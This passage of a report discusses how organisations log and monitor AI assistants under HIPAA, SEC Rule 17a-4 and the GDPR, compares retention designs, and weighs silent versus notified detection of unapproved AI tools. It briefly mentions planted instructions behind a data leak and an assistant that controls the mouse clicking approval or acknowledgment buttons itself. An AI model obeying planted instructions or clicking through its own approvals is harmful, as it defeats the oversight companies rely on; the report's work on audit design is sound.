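Some sector rules outside the EU push companies to keep more records. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing or using electronic patient data. They must also assign each user a unique name or number for tracking, and regularly review records such as audit logs.

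If a nurse's AI assistant opens a patient's file, the hospital therefore has to record the access. The rule predates AI agents and doesn't list the fields an entry must contain, so it is open to interpretation whether naming only the nurse is enough. The rule defines a user as a "person or entity" with authorised access, which gives some support to the view that an agent needs its own identifier. The duty to examine activity also supports this view, since a reviewer can't examine the assistant's behaviour if the log attributes it to the nurse.

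The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years but sets no separate period for raw audit logs. A hospital that applies the six-year period to its logs would have to export Claude's session transcripts within Anthropic's 30-day limit for HIPAA organisations. The US health department proposed a major revision of the rule in January 2025, so hospitals should check the current text.

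Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokerage firms to keep copies of the communications they send and receive in connection with their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. The rule almost certainly covers an email to a client, whether a broker or her assistant wrote it. Whether it covers prompts is less clear. If a broker asks a model which bond suits a client, the request might count as a business communication, or it might be closer to typing a figure into a calculator, so a cautious firm would keep it.

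The same rule lets firms store records electronically with an audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify the individual who made the change, "if applicable". If an assistant edits a record, a firm could argue that no individual did so and leave the field empty. A better reading is that the field should name both the assistant and the person it acted for, but the rule doesn't explicitly require this.

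A broker's office in Paris that keeps prompts because of an American rule would also need a lawful basis under the GDPR. The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so the office would need another one, probably legitimate interest.

### Collecting less

A company can limit what it collects and still be able to investigate. Suppose a customer reports the leaked addresses 40 days after the complaints summary went out. Four designs would leave the investigator with different evidence:

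| Design | Evidence after 40 days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only: user, agent, session, tool, file path, recipient and approval | The assistant read the spreadsheet and sent the email | No way to tell a mistake from a planted instruction or a request |
| Metadata, plus the text of sessions that trigger a rule | The whole session, if the rule was triggered | Only metadata if it wasn't |
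| All text for 30 days, then metadata | Metadata | Everyone's prompts are stored for a month |
| All text for six months, with restricted access | The whole session | A large archive of sensitive text |

The second design is hard to build because a rule can be triggered late in a session. In the complaints case, a rule about outgoing customer data might not be triggered until the assistant sent the email, more than a minute after the analyst typed her request. The program therefore has to hold each session's text temporarily and delete it at the end if no rule has been triggered. Holding the text briefly still counts as processing under the GDPR, but far less text remains that anyone could misuse. If 2% of the 20,000 daily sessions in the earlier example triggered a rule, the company would store the text of 400 sessions a day.

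This is probably the best compromise for ordinary office work, because the most serious disputes tend to involve data that left the company. But a rule can miss a case nobody anticipated, so it may be worth keeping all the text for a few weeks when an agent has access to especially sensitive files.

Restricting access can reduce the harm from the records a company keeps. The company could let only certain roles read conversations, as Purview does. It could also require approval from two people in different departments, then log each time somebody opens a session. Metadata needs some protection too, since a path such as `/hr/dismissals/osei.docx` reveals a lot without any text from the file.

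A short retention period works only if it covers every copy. If the appliance maker used Claude and promised its employees to delete prompts after 30 days, but left Anthropic's six-year default in place, the promise would be false.

### Silent discovery or notice?

A company can look for unapproved AI tools without interrupting anyone. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance for its discovery tool, under which "end users are not notified or affected". Their own Agent Detector shows employees a notice that they have to acknowledge. The notice names the tools found and the company's policy, and reappears as long as an unapproved tool remains.

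There is a good case for starting silently. Employees who see a notice may change what they do, so the company would get a less accurate picture of normal use. A new detector also makes mistakes, and if false notices appeared on hundreds of laptops, employees would quickly learn to ignore them. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent first phase to measure false alarms and complete the list of approved tools, and they warn that repeated notices about approved tools may tire employees.

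But most people who use unapproved tools do so in good faith. If r.osei learns from a notice that the company has an approved way to process warranty claims, he may switch to it that afternoon. An entry on a list he never sees won't change what he does. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking tools too early can push people towards personal devices, where the company loses even its partial view of what they do. A notice could also improve the evidence, because an employee who learns within an hour that a script is running under her account can still remember whether she started it.

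The two approaches can be combined if "silent" means only that no window pops up, rather than that employees don't know about the monitoring. A company in Lyon can run its first scans without pop-ups if it has already informed employees in general terms and consulted the works council. Keeping the monitoring secret needs a much stronger reason. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket where the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft and the filming lasted ten days. That ruling offers little support for secretly scanning every employee's laptop each hour for an indefinite period.

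Acknowledgment of a notice records a click from r.osei's account on the button beneath a particular version of the policy. This helps to show that the company informed him, but it doesn't amount to consent or make excessive monitoring lawful. As with approval prompts, an assistant that controls the mouse could have clicked the button.
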